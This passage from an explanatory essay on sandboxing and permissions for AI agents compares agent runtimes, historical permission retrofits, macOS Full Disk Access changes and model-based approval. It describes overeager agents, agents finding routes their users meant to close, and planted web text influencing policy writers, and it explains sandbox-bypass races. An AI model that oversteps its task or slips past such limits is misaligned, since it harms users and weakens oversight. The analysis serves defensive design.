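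The design for Git shows how much code a narrow interface can require. The model can use only a fixed set of operations and can't supply its own command-line options, because some of Git's options and settings can start other programs. Before making a change, it must present a token from an earlier inspection of the repository. If the repository has changed since then, the runtime rejects the change. Agent libOS can push to a remote repository that is already configured, but its pull requests are simulations stored locally. Dana's agent could fix the test and push the commit, but it couldn't open the pull request on GitHub.

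Zhang first tested the Agent libOS runtime on 33 scripted tasks. It completed all of them and carried out 119 effects, none of them unauthorized. On the same tasks, a simple wrapper around the tools carried out 29 effects, 20 of them unauthorized. This comparison favours Agent libOS because Zhang deliberately left protections out of the wrapper. Zhang also removed one protection at a time, which is a more informative test. Without the rule that limits a copied process's rights, one of 120 effects was unauthorized.

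In 12 further runs, a real model maintained a repository, used a web page, did research or analysed data. All 12 met the safety and task requirements. The other 30 runs compared two ways of showing tools to the model. The tests used one model configuration and a small set of tasks, so the results show that useful work is possible under these limits, but not how often an agent would fail on unfamiliar work.

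Agent libOS runs as an ordinary Python process, and Zhang says it isn't a kernel sandbox. A native program that the agent is allowed to run can use the host account's access without going through the runtime. Zhang recommends putting such programs in containers or microVMs when stronger isolation is needed.

Its capabilities also differ from Hardy's in that the agent doesn't choose which authority to use. To access a file, the agent supplies a path, and the runtime checks whether any of the process's capabilities covers it. The agent could therefore still become a confused deputy, as Hardy's compiler did.

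#### AgentKernel

AgentKernel would enforce permissions closer to the system calls. Each agent gets a signed identity card that sets the maximum permissions it can ever have. Before a tool starts, AgentKernel works out which files and network destinations the tool may use and loads those limits into Linux with eBPF, which runs small checking programs inside the kernel. The limits also apply to every process the tool starts.

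A parent agent can give a child agent only some of its own permissions, and the child's card can't outlast the parent's. Revoking the parent's card also revokes the cards of all its descendants. Zou and colleagues argue that this is safer than relying on policy rules alone, because a careless rule can't grant more than the signed card allows. Someone still has to set that limit correctly at the start.

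Permissions from different sources combine by intersection:

*S*<sub>effective</sub> = *S*<sub>developer</sub> ∩ *S*<sub>operator</sub> ∩ *S*<sub>context</sub>

AgentKernel permits an action only if the agent's developer, the organization running the agent and the current situation all allow it. Intersecting permissions this way makes sense for three limits on one agent, but AgentKernel also does it when an agent combines several skills, which are packaged abilities. Suppose one of Dana's skills may only edit files and another may only fetch web pages. Taken literally, the intersection of their permissions allows neither action. In a capability system, each skill could keep its own references, and the agent could use both skills without giving the file editor access to the web.

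AgentKernel's guarantees hold only if all access to models, tools and stored data passes through it. They fail if a tool has kept an old access token or has another route to the data. AgentKernel's trusted computing base is also large, and includes language models used to screen inputs and actions for safety. Zou and colleagues acknowledge both problems and list formal proofs, speed tests and attacks by independent testers as future work.

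#### AgenticOS

AgenticOS goes furthest by giving up the Unix system-call interface. Before an agent starts, it submits a manifest, a structured description of the inputs, outputs and tools that its task needs. A builder then creates an environment with only the matching functions. An agent that hasn't declared any network use gets no network functions. Even an agent with full permissions never receives general calls such as `open`, `socket` or `execve`. It uses narrower functions such as `ReadDeclaredDoc`, `ApplyPatch` and `RunUnitTest`.

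Even without the general calls, an agent can combine the remaining ones in dangerous ways. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an agent that fetches internal data, has a model summarize it, writes the summary to a document and uploads the document. They propose labeling data by source and requiring human approval for risky transfers. They acknowledge that no analysis can fully determine what arbitrary code is meant to do, and that an agent could still leak small amounts of information through the timing or length of its output.

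The proposed kernel is very small, but the layer above it has to interpret requests, apply policies and track data. Zhao and colleagues say this layer would have a more complex trusted computing base than the kernel. A proof about the kernel would leave most of the layer's decisions unverified.

Existing software can't run unmodified in an AgenticOS environment. Dana's agent could call `RunUnitTest`, but the system would still need a safe place to run the tests, because they contain code the agent has just written. New tools have to pass analysis, testing and signing before an agent can use them, which would be slow for an agent that writes a new script every few minutes. Zhao and colleagues would let agents create such tools in a separate development environment with few controls. Much of a coding agent's work would probably take place there, outside AgenticOS's protections.

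## What earlier permission retrofits cost

AgenticOS gives up existing software, which makes sense only if nobody can tightly restrict that software without unacceptable drawbacks. The four views disagree about whether this is possible, but engineers have been adding permissions to old programs since the 1990s, and their experience provides some evidence. Their projects had five kinds of drawbacks: code changes, policy writing, lost functions, slower execution, and user support when something broke.

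### Janus and Systrace

In the mid-1990s, web browsers passed many downloaded files to helper programs. MIT's lecture notes *System call interposition* (2025) give the example of Netscape opening a document in Ghostscript, which let the document read and write the user's other files and start programs. *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications* (Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues, 1996) presented Janus, which confined such helpers without changing them. Janus used a tracing facility in the Solaris operating system to stop a helper at each dangerous system call and decide whether to allow it. The slowdown was negligible. *Advanced Topics in Operating Systems, CS262* (Brewer, 1998) described the goal as "safety not correctness", meaning that a confined program might break but could not do harm.

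Janus made its decisions in a separate program outside the kernel. *Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) described how that program's information could differ from the kernel's. A policy might, for example, let a web server accept TCP connections on port 80 but forbid it to receive UDP traffic there.

1. The server creates a UDP socket, which the kernel numbers 6, and a TCP socket, numbered 7. Janus records both types.
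2. The server closes socket 7 and calls `dup2(6,7)`, which makes 7 another number for the UDP socket.
3. Janus doesn't track `dup2`, so its record still lists 7 as TCP.
4. The server asks to use socket 7 on port 80. Janus approves, and the kernel attaches a UDP socket to the port.

Experienced Unix programmers had written this code and several other people had read it, but nobody noticed the mistake until a rewrite years later. The fix was to get the socket's type from the kernel instead of keeping a separate record of it.

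Even a correct check could be out of date by the time the kernel acted on it. After Janus approved a path, another process could change a symbolic link in the path before the kernel opened the file. Garfinkel discusses three rules that seem to prevent this.

| Rule | How a program could get around it |
|---|---|
| Forbid new links to files with restricted access | Rename a link that already exists |
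| Forbid creating or renaming links | Rename a folder that contains a link |
| Refuse to open a path that ends in a link | Use a path with a link in the middle |

Janus did not support programs with several threads, because they created more of these races. Few Linux programs used threads in 2003, but today the same restriction would rule out browsers and many build tools.

Refusing a system call could also make a program less safe. Some background services start with administrator rights and then give them up by calling `setuid`. Garfinkel found several common FreeBSD services that never checked whether the call worked, so a sandbox that refused it would leave them running with full rights. On Solaris, the tracing facility could report a refused call only as "interrupted", and some programs hung because they kept retrying it. Garfinkel recommends giving a program its own copy of a sensitive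 resource where possible, instead of refusing access. Bubblewrap does something similar when it builds a separate file tree.

Later versions of Janus moved the delicate work into a kernel module of fewer than 2,000 lines. The module copied each system call's arguments to where the program couldn't alter them, and used the kernel's own code to interpret paths. Systrace, which Provos developed in 2002, had a similar design. In *Improving Host Security with System Call Policies* (2003), he reported no significant slowdown. NetBSD and OpenBSD both included Systrace by default, according to Tzanidakis in *Add an extra layer of security with systrace*.

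However, few people made good use of Systrace. In a 2015 presentation, OpenBSD's developers said its only success was in the part of the remote-login program OpenSSH that handles users before they log in. They said that Systrace was hard to use intelligently and still had races between check and use. NetBSD removed it in 2007 and OpenBSD in 2016.

Seccomp, Landlock and Seatbelt avoid most of these races because their checks run inside the kernel. But a harness that checks file paths itself, as Claude Code and Cowork do for their built-in file tools, has to avoid the mistakes Garfinkel described.

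### SELinux's policies

SELinux, which began at the US National Security Agency, also works inside the kernel. It labels every process and file, and refuses any action that no rule allows for the labels involved. Its main drawback was the work of writing the rules. *Inside SELinux on Fedora Core 3* (Edge, 2004) examined the policy for `ntpd`, a service that keeps a computer's clock accurate. The policy had to cover every type of file and folder the service used, its network port, the kinds of socket it could create, a source of random numbers and permission to change its own scheduling priority. Edge called the level of detail "rather eye opening" for such a simple program.

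Fedora, a Linux distribution sponsored by Red Hat, first tried a strict SELinux policy that covered the whole system. Testing exposed hundreds of problems in the policy, and Fedora's developers concluded that no single strict policy could suit every setup. Walters (2004), in *please try SELinux again*, wrote that a high percentage of Fedora's own developers had turned SELinux off during testing. According to eWeek, Fedora Core 2 came with SELinux off by default because it was too strict for some users.

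Fedora Core 3 switched to a targeted SELinux policy, which confined nine network services and was on by default. Everything else ran in a category named `unconfined_t`. The Fedora Project's *Discussion of Policies* explains that programs in this category have the same access as they would without SELinux. Later versions confined most system services but not users' own programs, so an agent that Dana started from her shell would be unconfined too.

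The targeted policy could succeed because a service such as `ntpd` does much the same job on every computer, so a few experts could write its rules once and distribute them to everybody. Nobody could do that for the programs on a developer's laptop, because each developer combines them differently.

### Polaris and User Account Control

Polaris, an experimental package from HP Labs for Windows XP, dealt with the programs that Fedora left unconfined. Its developers wanted to stop viruses in documents and web pages from using all of the user's authority, without changing Windows or the applications. If Dana had double-clicked a spreadsheet on a computer with Polaris, this would have happened:

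1. Polaris copied the spreadsheet to a folder that a restricted account could reach.
2. It started a synchronizer, which copied changes between that file and the original.
3. It started Excel under the restricted account, which had no access to her other documents.

When a user chose "Open" in Excel's menu, Polaris replaced the usual dialog with its own, called a powerbox, and gave Excel the file the user picked. Polaris worked on copies because programs such as Word create temporary files next to the document, and letting them do that in the original folder would have exposed the folder's other files to them.

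From June 2005, 25 people at HP and a few outside it used the first test version. One executive worked with it for several days before anyone told him it was there. The developers reported that several users had encountered viruses, none of which damaged anything outside the restricted accounts. The trial was small and run by the developers themselves, but it shows that ordinary office programs could work with far less access than Windows gave them.

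Many 3D games and the encryption program PGP didn't run under Polaris. Some commands in Cygwin, which provides a Unix-style shell on Windows, changed files' ACLs in ways that conflicted with Polaris. When something failed, users could use a menu to start the program without protection. Polaris also didn't limit network access, so a virus could still send out the document the user was editing. HP released a second test version in 2006 but had no plans for a product.

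Spreadsheets that referred to other spreadsheets also worked badly, because the user had opened only the first one. That was an occasional nuisance in an office, but whenever Dana asks for a build, the compiler opens hundreds of files she has never chosen individually. A powerbox can still help her choose a project folder, but someone has to work out in advance what else the compiler needs.

Microsoft set an easier goal with User Account Control, introduced in Windows Vista. Many people used administrator accounts because their programs were written to run with administrator rights. Vista ran programs with ordinary rights even when an administrator had logged in, and prompted the user before giving a program more. To keep old programs working, it also redirected some of their writes. If a program tried to save its settings in `Program Files`, Windows silently wrote them to a private copy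 in the user's profile, much as Garfinkel had recommended.

The change still caused a lot of work for other companies. In 2008 Microsoft said about 775,000 different programs had triggered permission prompts in Vista's first months. The number fell to about 168,000 by August 2008 as developers updated their software.

User Account Control has run on far more computers than Polaris did, but it mainly protects Windows from the user's programs. It does little to protect the user's own files, so Dana's agent could read her private key without triggering a prompt.

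### Pledge and unveil

OpenBSD's developers chose to change the programs. With `pledge`, which they introduced in 2015, a program declares the kinds of operation it will use from then on, and the kernel kills it if it tries anything else. Each kind has a short name that stands for a group of system calls, so programmers don't need to list the calls one by one. A companion call, `unveil`, limits which files the program can reach. A program that only reads Dana's project might contain these lines:

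```c
unveil("/home/dana/parser", "r");
pledge("stdio rpath", NULL);
```

The first line makes the project folder readable and hides other files. The second lets the program read files and do basic input and output, but not open network connections.

*Pledge, and Unveil, in OpenBSD* (Beck, 2018) describes how OpenBSD's version of `ntpd` divides its work among three processes. One exchanges messages with time servers, another looks up their addresses, and the third sets the clock. Each declares only what its job requires. By 2018, about 40 of the programs that come with OpenBSD used `unveil`.

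The same people maintain OpenBSD's kernel and its basic programs, so they could adjust either when something failed. They couldn't do this for all the software their users might install. Kees Cook, a Linux security developer, pointed out on his codeblog that the OpenBSD kernel lets programs run even if they have made no pledge.

Pledges also don't carry over when a process switches to running a different program. OpenBSD (2017) explains that the new program should make its own. This makes it practical to restrict a shell, which has to start programs with all sorts of needs, but pledging Dana's harness would not confine the commands it runs. OpenBSD has an option to set limits for the next program in advance, which Beck called "not easy to use". An agent's harness needs a command that can confine any program from outside. Beck hoped for one, perhaps able to confine even a whole software build,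 but thought it was still some way off.

### The fresh start on phones

When Apple and Google opened their phone systems to outside developers in 2008, they had no old applications to keep working, so both could give each application its own storage and refuse access to most other things by default. *An Historical Analysis of the SEAndroid Policy Evolution* (Im, Chen and Wallach, 2018) explains that Android runs every application under its own Unix user ID. The kernel check that treats all of Dana's programs alike on her laptop therefore keeps applications apart on her phone.

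Before Android 6.0, users had to accept all of an application's permissions to install it. Since then, applications have had to ask for permissions while running, and users can refuse a permission or withdraw it later. Developers had to write their software for these rules from the start. The rules suit a photo editor or a game better than Dana's build, in which a shell, a compiler and a version-control program all work on the same folder.

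Starting afresh didn't end the work of writing policy. Android adopted SELinux in 2013, mainly to protect its system services. Im and colleagues analysed 16,100 changes to Android's SELinux policy between 2012 and 2018. They counted the rules, but a single rule can cover thousands of cases, so they also counted the individual permissions the rules grant. Each permission allows one type of process to take one action on one type of object. Both counts grew roughly exponentially, except between mid-2013 and mid-2015.

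One change in that period, labelled "Make all domains unconfined", cut the number of rules from about 1,000 to 200. The shorter policy was less strict, because the number of individual permissions rose from 214,000 to more than 2.3 million. Google's engineers wanted to stop the policy from blocking legitimate actions, and planned to tighten it again over time. Like Fedora, they made SELinux usable by first giving up most of its restrictions, even though they controlled the whole system.

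### How many programs use a sandbox

Alhindi and Hallett's *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems* (2024) provides the most direct evidence on adoption. In 2023 they searched the source code of nearly all the packages in four open-source systems for programs that restrict themselves with seccomp, Landlock, Capsicum, `pledge` or `unveil`. They also checked which processes were using these features just after a newly installed system started.

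| | Packages examined | Packages that sandbox themselves | Sandboxed processes after start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian | 59,893 | 0.68% | 5 of 120 |
| Fedora | 63,706 | 0.62% | 16 of 137 |
| OpenBSD | 7,700 | 1.48% | 33 of 36 |
| FreeBSD | 30,763 | 0.14% | 3 of 47 |

OpenBSD's developers had confined nearly every program that starts with their system. The packages are mostly software written by other people, and very few of them used a sandbox, even on OpenBSD. No package on any of the systems used Landlock to confine itself.

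The percentages are rough. Of Debian's 406 sandboxed packages, 97 were versions of Firefox, and many more packages depended on a sandboxed one. The search also missed restrictions applied from outside a program, such as SELinux rules. It therefore measures how rarely developers restrict their own programs, but not how many of those programs would work in a sandbox like the one in Codex.

Differences in effort may explain some of this. The developer of `gmid`, a small server, wrote 549 lines of code for seccomp, 96 for `pledge` and `unveil`, and 28 for Capsicum. For seccomp and Capsicum he also had to split the server into two processes, because the server runs scripts that may need more access than it does, and under those two mechanisms a child process inherits its parent's limits.

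In *Playing in the Sandbox*, Alhindi and Hallett (2025) watched seven developers who had used seccomp before. Each had an hour to confine a 115-line program that checks whether a server is reachable and keeps a log. All seven solutions were different, though Alhindi and Hallett had expected them to be similar. The six that worked allowed 9 to 27 system calls and added 19 to 298 lines of code. Two developers forgot a call that the program needs when it exits after an error. Two allowed every call the program makes while starting up, including calls it never needs again, and one of these had copied the list from a tool that records system calls.

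Seven people are too few to show how common such mistakes are. But if experienced developers disagree about which permissions a fixed 115-line program needs, they are unlikely to produce a precise list for a compiler, and even less likely to produce one for commands that a model has yet to write.

### Which costs carry over to agents

Some of these costs are much lower for an agent than they were for earlier projects, but others remain.

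| Cost | In earlier retrofits | For an agent's commands |
|---|---|---|
| Changed code | High for `pledge` and phone applications | Low, because the harness applies the limits from outside |
| Written policy | High for SELinux | Low for broad limits, high for exact ones |
| Lost functions | Moderate for Polaris, higher for strict SELinux | Lower if the agent can find another way to do the task |
| Slower execution | Small for Janus and Systrace | Small for kernel sandboxes, sometimes large for virtual machines |
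| Support | High for strict SELinux and Vista | Uncertain, since the agent can solve some problems itself |

Policy is the most persistent difficulty. Codex limits it much as Fedora did, by leaving out the restrictions most likely to break things, which for Codex are limits on reading. The earlier projects suggest that this is a sensible place to start, but that the omitted restrictions can stay omitted for a long time.

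An agent's main advantage is that it can respond to a refusal. An agent that isn't allowed to install a package system-wide can install it in the project folder instead, whereas a service that ignores a failed `setuid` call can't change its plan. A harness can therefore start with tighter limits than Fedora's users would have tolerated, because many failures may only require the agent to try again, without taking up a person's afternoon.

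To adapt, the agent has to learn that something was refused, and old programs often hide this. For instance, when a program tries to open a file outside its `unveil` list, OpenBSD reports that the file doesn't exist. A compiler would then report a missing library, and the agent might waste several turns reinstalling it. Bubblewrap can cause the same confusion when it leaves a folder out of the file tree. The harness should therefore tell the model which accesses the sandbox blocked, separately from the command's own output. MXC's learning mode already records this information on Windows.

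The drawback of an agent's ability to adapt is that, when looking for another way to finish a task, it may find one that its user meant to close, such as the route through the shell that Li and colleagues found. Ordinary programs rarely do this by accident, but limits on an agent have to cover the alternatives too.

None of these projects gave a wide range of unmodified programs exactly the access each task required. Polaris came closest, but only for a small group of users and mostly for programs that worked on one document at a time. Users did accept broad limits once those limits stopped interfering with ordinary work. For Dana's compiler and test runner, the realistic choice is to limit writes and network access, and to hide secrets where her tools allow it. The agent's own tools are more like phone applications, because someone has to write them anyway and can limit their access from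 the start. For example, `push_branch` can be written with access to only one branch.

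## Who decides what an agent may do

Operating systems and gateways can enforce very detailed permissions, but somebody has to choose them. Codex can hide Dana's private key if she writes a stricter profile, and a Cedar rule can limit an agent to one branch if an administrator names the branch. If nobody makes these choices well, the agent gets broad access even though the system can enforce much narrower permissions.

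| Source of the decision | What it can draw on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The user, at each prompt | What she wants done | She has little time to work out what a command does |
| A developer or administrator, in advance | How the tools work and what the organization forbids | They don't know the task |
| A model, before or during the task | The request, and sometimes the user's past answers | It makes mistakes, and planted text may influence it |
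| A record of earlier attempts | What programs really tried to use | It doesn't distinguish needed access from harmful access |

### Asking the user each time

Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely and asked the user before every write, shell command or network connection. Anthropic thought this was reasonable because most of its users were developers, who could judge a command. Anthropic says users approved about 93 percent of the prompts, based on its usage data. Within weeks it saw approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as they receive more of them.

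Users approved 93 percent of the requests, and people find it hard to keep reading questions when the answer is nearly always yes. The approval rate doesn't measure mistakes, because a perfectly careful user would also have approved 93 percent if that share of the requests were harmless.

In 2012, when Android users still had to accept an application's permissions before installing it, Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 users online and watched 25 in a laboratory. Only 17 percent paid attention to permissions during installation, and only 3 percent of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

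Asking for permission while the application runs, as Android has done since version 6.0, gives the user more context, but the answer also covers later uses that the user may see differently. In 2015, Wijesekera and colleagues gave 36 people phones that recorded applications' access to sensitive data for a week. When shown examples afterwards, the participants said they would have blocked over a third of the requests. Asking every time was impractical because applications used the data far too often.

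Wu, Yang and colleagues argue in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* that neither granting permissions at installation nor asking the user each time suits agents. Nobody knows at installation what an agent will need, and a single request may need so many pieces of data that constantly asking the user would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

Anthropic responded with the sandbox built on Seatbelt and bubblewrap, which it says cut permission prompts by 84 percent. If Dana used to see 50 prompts a day, she would now see eight. The others disappeared because Anthropic decided in advance that reading files and writing in the workspace needed no approval. The figure measures how often Dana is interrupted. She has more time for each remaining prompt, but she is no better at judging them.

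Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. This is a sensible way to supervise edits that Git can undo. It works less well for actions that can't be undone, such as leaking a password, and it becomes harder as agents write longer commands or work in groups.

### Apple's Full Disk Access

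A system can also let the user grant one broad permission instead of many narrow ones, as macOS does with Full Disk Access. Since macOS 10.15, Apple has required applications to get the user's consent before opening files in the Documents, Downloads and Desktop folders, in iCloud Drive and on network volumes. It had begun protecting the data of Mail, Messages and Safari a year earlier, as TidBITS's *Mojave’s New Security and Privacy Protections Face Usability Challenges* (2018) describes. These checks depend on which application is requesting access, so they are stricter than the Unix rule that treats all of Dana's programs alike.

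Full Disk Access lifts all of these restrictions for one application. The user has to turn it on in System Settings, and an application can't grant it to itself. Ordinary Unix permissions still apply.

A command-line agent has no window in which to ask for consent, so macOS applies the permissions of the application that started it. The Eclectic Light Company's *Why all this privacy protection?* (2025) explains that this is why many people give Full Disk Access to Terminal, the Mac's command-line application. If Dana has done so, an agent she starts there can read her mail and messages unless a sandbox stops it. This is again ambient authority, but it comes from an application instead of a user account. Refusing Terminal that access would not protect her private key, which is normally in a hidden folder that is missing from the list of protected locations in The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions,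 privacy and TCC* (2025).

Apple says it created Full Disk Access for backup software, but many other applications use it. Voorhees (2026), in *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*, found that only a handful of the applications with this access on his Mac were for backups. The others included launchers and a football game. Tsai, a developer, writes in *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening* (2026) that all but one of his applications use it, mostly to get around missing or faulty system functions. His spam filter needs the user's mail but not their messages or browsing history, and he can't request access to mail alone.

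Agents made this arrangement much riskier. A backup program copies files according to fixed rules, whereas an agent interprets what it reads and acts on it. According to Engadget's *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'*, the desktop applications for agents such as OpenClaw, Dots and Meta's Muse often encourage users to turn on Full Disk Access so that the agent can do more kinds of tasks.

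In September 2026, the technology columnist Jason Aten reported that Muse had accessed his messages although he thought he had denied permission. Meta disputes this, saying that Muse can read messages only if the user has turned on both Full Disk Access and a separate Messages connector (Shivam, 2026, *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink*). If Meta is right, then even a technology columnist misunderstood what he had allowed.

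Apple announced on 2 October that it would add controls, without naming Muse or Meta. In a notice to developers, it warned that the risks of this access "will grow substantially" as agents become more capable and autonomous.

### What macOS 27.3 changes

Apple gave the details in a second developer notice on 16 November, with the second test version of macOS 27.3. According to International Business Times' *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents*, the public release was expected in December.

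Apple's update also splits a related setting, Device Control and Data Access, which lets one application operate others. One of the new settings, Accessibility, is for assistive technology such as screen readers, and the other, System & App Protection Override, is for automation tools, including agents.

| | macOS 27.2 | macOS 27.3 test version |
|---|---|---|
| Files covered by a Full Disk Access grant | All of them | Chosen folders, or all of them |
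| Applications that an automation tool may control | All of them | Chosen ones, or all of them |
| Permission for each use | Not available | Optional for each controlled application |
| Sign that one application is controlling another | None | An indicator in the menu bar |

A user could let an agent control Mail but not Messages. According to Apple's *If an app asks for Full Disk Access*, a user who insists on granting everything has to click "Bypass System Protections", confirm each kind of access separately, such as reading and deleting all her data, and then enter her password.

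The new screens appear only for new requests. An agent that already has Full Disk Access keeps it until the user removes it. Developers of backup software and assistive technology can apply for an exemption that keeps the simpler process.

Choosing a folder this way is less natural than using a powerbox, where picking something to work on also grants access to it. In macOS 27.3 Dana has to leave her work, open System Settings, find the agent in a file dialog and then guess which folders it will need. Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, points out that an application still can't tell macOS which folders it needs or find out which ones the user has chosen, so it can only show instructions. Apple advises users who are unsure to contact the developer, so in practice the developer's documentation will often determine the choice that the dialog presents as the user's.

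Tsai would also like a read-only option, because he is more comfortable sharing data that an application can't damage. Another developer he quotes, Kevin Grant, doubts that applications will handle every combination of choices, or that users will understand them. The commentator John Gruber calls the design very considered and thinks it gives users more control.

The menu-bar indicator could also cause fatigue. Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026) reports complaints from testers that they couldn't dismiss it, even for window managers they had already approved. A warning that stays on all day for a harmless tool doesn't help users notice when an agent triggers it. It is too early to tell from Apple's test version whether the longer confirmation leads people to choose folders or just to click through more buttons.

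### Deciding in advance

A developer or administrator has time to think about a rule and test it. OpenClaw's Windows installer, for example, offers three permission profiles. The read-only profile lets the agent see the screen but not run commands, the standard profile adds commands and file editing, and the full profile adds camera, location and browser control. Users can then adjust individual permissions, for instance to make the agent ask before every screenshot.

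These profiles describe the kinds of actions an agent may take, but not which particular files or other resources it may act on. For example, a profile treats editing files as a single permission, but Dana's task requires editing files in only one project. Whoever wrote the profile couldn't have known which project, so the profile has to cover more projects than the task needs or leave the choice to the user.

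Deciding in advance works best for limits that stay the same from task to task. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, for example, lets administrators restrict which folders employees may share with the virtual machine, so the limit doesn't depend on each employee's judgement.

### Predicting the user's answer

Software could ask users for permission less often by learning to predict their answers. In 2017, Wijesekera and colleagues followed 131 Android users and built a program that predicted their permission decisions correctly 96.8 percent of the time. It made about a quarter as many errors as asking only at first use. Prediction may be harder for agents, which keep encountering new kinds of data, than for phones, which have a short, fixed list of sensitive resources.

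Wu and colleagues tested the idea for agents in a paper for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They recruited 205 adults in the United States and removed two for invalid responses. Participants imagined they were training a personal assistant for tasks in areas such as travel, health and finance. Each answered 20 questions about sharing data, choosing "always", "never", or a yes or no that applied only once. Five of the questions included data that the task didn't need, and the instructions warned that this could happen.

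Before answering, participants also picked out the data they thought each task required, so the researchers could compare belief with behaviour.

| Did the task need the data? | Did the participant think so? | How often the participant shared it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 89% |
| Yes | No | 67% |
| No | Yes | 78% |
| No | No | 38% |

People shared data they had correctly recognized as unnecessary more than a third of the time. No participant shared exactly what the tasks needed every time, and fewer than one in five did so for at least 90 percent of the data. The scenarios were imaginary, so people might be more careful with their real bank details, or less careful when busy.

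When a task needed sensitive data, participants often withheld it. They withheld a Social Security number 46 percent of the time, passport information 54 percent and a child's name 65 percent. Wu and colleagues count these cases as errors of too little permission, but many were probably deliberate. Half of those who withheld an account password had named finance as an area that worried them. A policy that grants exactly what a task requires can therefore go against the user's wishes.

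The prediction program combined two methods. A language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, received the participant's earlier decisions and details such as their age group and trust in AI. A second program suggested answers based on the choices of people who had decided similarly.

The combination was right on 85.1 percent of 7,563 decisions by 181 participants. It would have granted 15.2 percent of the requests that people refused and refused 14.8 percent of those they allowed. Because people allowed most requests, a program that granted every request would have been right 69 percent of the time, but it would also have shared everything they wanted to keep private. The predictor was right 66.9 percent of the time without any history of a person's decisions, and 77.7 percent of the time with answers to between one and four earlier queries.

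The test included only "always" and "never" answers. Participants had given these permanent answers less than half the time for data the tasks needed, so the accuracy figure leaves out most of the cases where people wanted to be asked again.

A cautious version acted only when its confidence was high. It was right in 94.4 percent of those cases, but they made up only about a quarter of the requests, and it left the rest to the user.

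Prediction is also hardest where a mistake would do the most harm. Participants largely agreed about sharing their music history but split almost evenly over account credentials and driver's license numbers, so other people's answers are little help in predicting what a particular person wants. Wu and colleagues suggest leaving such data out of automatic decisions. They also found that when the suggestion from similar users was wrong, the language model still tended to follow it. For one participant, who shared freely in some areas and refused in others, the predictor was right only 49 percent of the time.

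### Letting a model approve actions

Claude Code's auto mode uses a model to approve safer actions without asking the user. According to Anthropic, it catches about 83 percent of "overeager" behaviours before they happen. An agent is overeager when it does more than the user wanted, such as deleting branches when she asked only for a list.

A model can judge such cases better than a kernel can because it can compare an action with the request, and it doesn't get tired. But an 83 percent catch rate means that roughly one overeager action in six still goes ahead. The rate also doesn't measure how often the model stops actions that the user wanted, so a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100 percent.

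Anthropic says that model-based defences aren't enough on their own, and that auto mode is meant for situations where limits on the agent's environment aren't available. Where those limits do exist, the order of the checks affects how much a mistaken approval can allow. In Agent libOS, approval can't make up for a missing capability, so a mistaken approval can allow only what the agent's permissions already covered. If approval can instead release a command from the sandbox, one mistaken approval gives that command all of Dana's access.

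### Policies written by models

A model could also write the rules before the agent starts. If Dana asks the agent to fix a failing test, the model might propose write access to the project, plus access to one documentation site and one branch. Ordinary code would then enforce the rules, and Dana could read them once instead of answering questions while the agent works.

The hard part is choosing what the policy writer may read. Conseca, which Lillian Tsai and Eugene Bagdasarian proposed in 2025, writes its policy only from the user's request and other trusted information, so a sentence planted on a web page can't widen it. But Dana's request doesn't mention the settings file that her compiler reads from another folder, so a policy based on the request alone might leave that file out. Progent can have a model revise its rules as tool results arrive. That helps with surprises like the settings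 file, but the results may contain text an attacker wrote to broaden the rules.

A fair test of such policies has to count both the permissions granted without need and the tasks that fail because a permission is missing, using the same set of tasks. Either number alone is easy to improve, since a policy that allows everything never causes a failure and one that allows nothing never grants too much. In 2025, Bühler and colleagues had a model write permission lists for popular MCP servers from their source code and reported 80.9 percent accuracy. That is encouraging for a first draft, but the figure doesn't show whether the errors were mostly unneeded permissions or missing ones. The model also worked from existing code, which is easier than predicting the commands an agent will choose.

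Wu and colleagues report both kinds of error, at about 15 percent each, but they measured agreement with people's wishes about personal data, not what a program needs to work. If errors in file and network policies are anywhere near as common, a long task that needs dozens of permissions would rarely get a policy without a mistake. The evidence so far supports using a model to draft a policy that a person or a test run then corrects, but not letting the draft take effect unchecked unless there is a fixed limit on what it can allow.

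### Learning from what the agent tried to use

Recording what a program tries to do is a good way to find permissions missing from its policy. Systrace could watch a program during a training run and turn its system calls into a policy. SELinux's `audit2allow` tool converts logged refusals into rules permitting the same actions. MXC's learning modes do a similar job on Windows.

As with MXC's reports, somebody has to check the result for access a program shouldn't have, and reviewing a long list of file paths can cause the same fatigue as answering a long series of prompts.

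Using records of an agent's past activity to remove access is safer than using them to grant it, because a mistake then causes a refusal instead of a leak. If an agent has had access to a mailbox for a month and never opened it, the harness could suggest withdrawing that access. The Mac offers little help with this. Tsai complained in October that users can't see what an application with Full Disk Access has done. Earlier versions of macOS usually listed applications that had tried to open protected folders, so the user could grant access by clicking a switch, but this gave the application access to everything. The test version of macOS 27.3 no longer seems to list them. A log of the folders an agent had opened would be more useful, because the user could replace full access with access to those folders instead of guessing which ones it needs.

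Dana's employer could set one rule that bars every agent from private keys and payroll files. The harness's developer could supply a profile for her compiler, corrected with records from test runs on trusted code. Dana would name the project and the branch, which she has to do anyway to describe the job. Within those limits, a model could sort the remaining requests and pass on to her the ones that need a person's decision, such as a request to change a second repository. She can answer such requests without reading any shell commands.

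## Whether the limits hold against mistakes, attacks and capable agents

A well-chosen policy protects Dana only if the agent can't get past it, by accident or on purpose. Limits can fail in three ways, and each needs a different fix.

| Failure | Example on Dana's laptop | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The enforcement code has a flaw | The policy hides her private key, but a bug lets the agent read it | Fix the code |
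| The policy allows too much | The policy leaves the key readable | Narrow the policy |
| Permitted actions combine into harm | The agent may read customer records and may post comments, so it posts the records | Add a rule about sequences or data flows |

### Complete mediation

Every limit depends on complete mediation, which means checking each relevant action. Saltzer and Schroeder applied this requirement to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. They were also sceptical of systems that reuse an earlier approval to save time, because the permission may have changed since.

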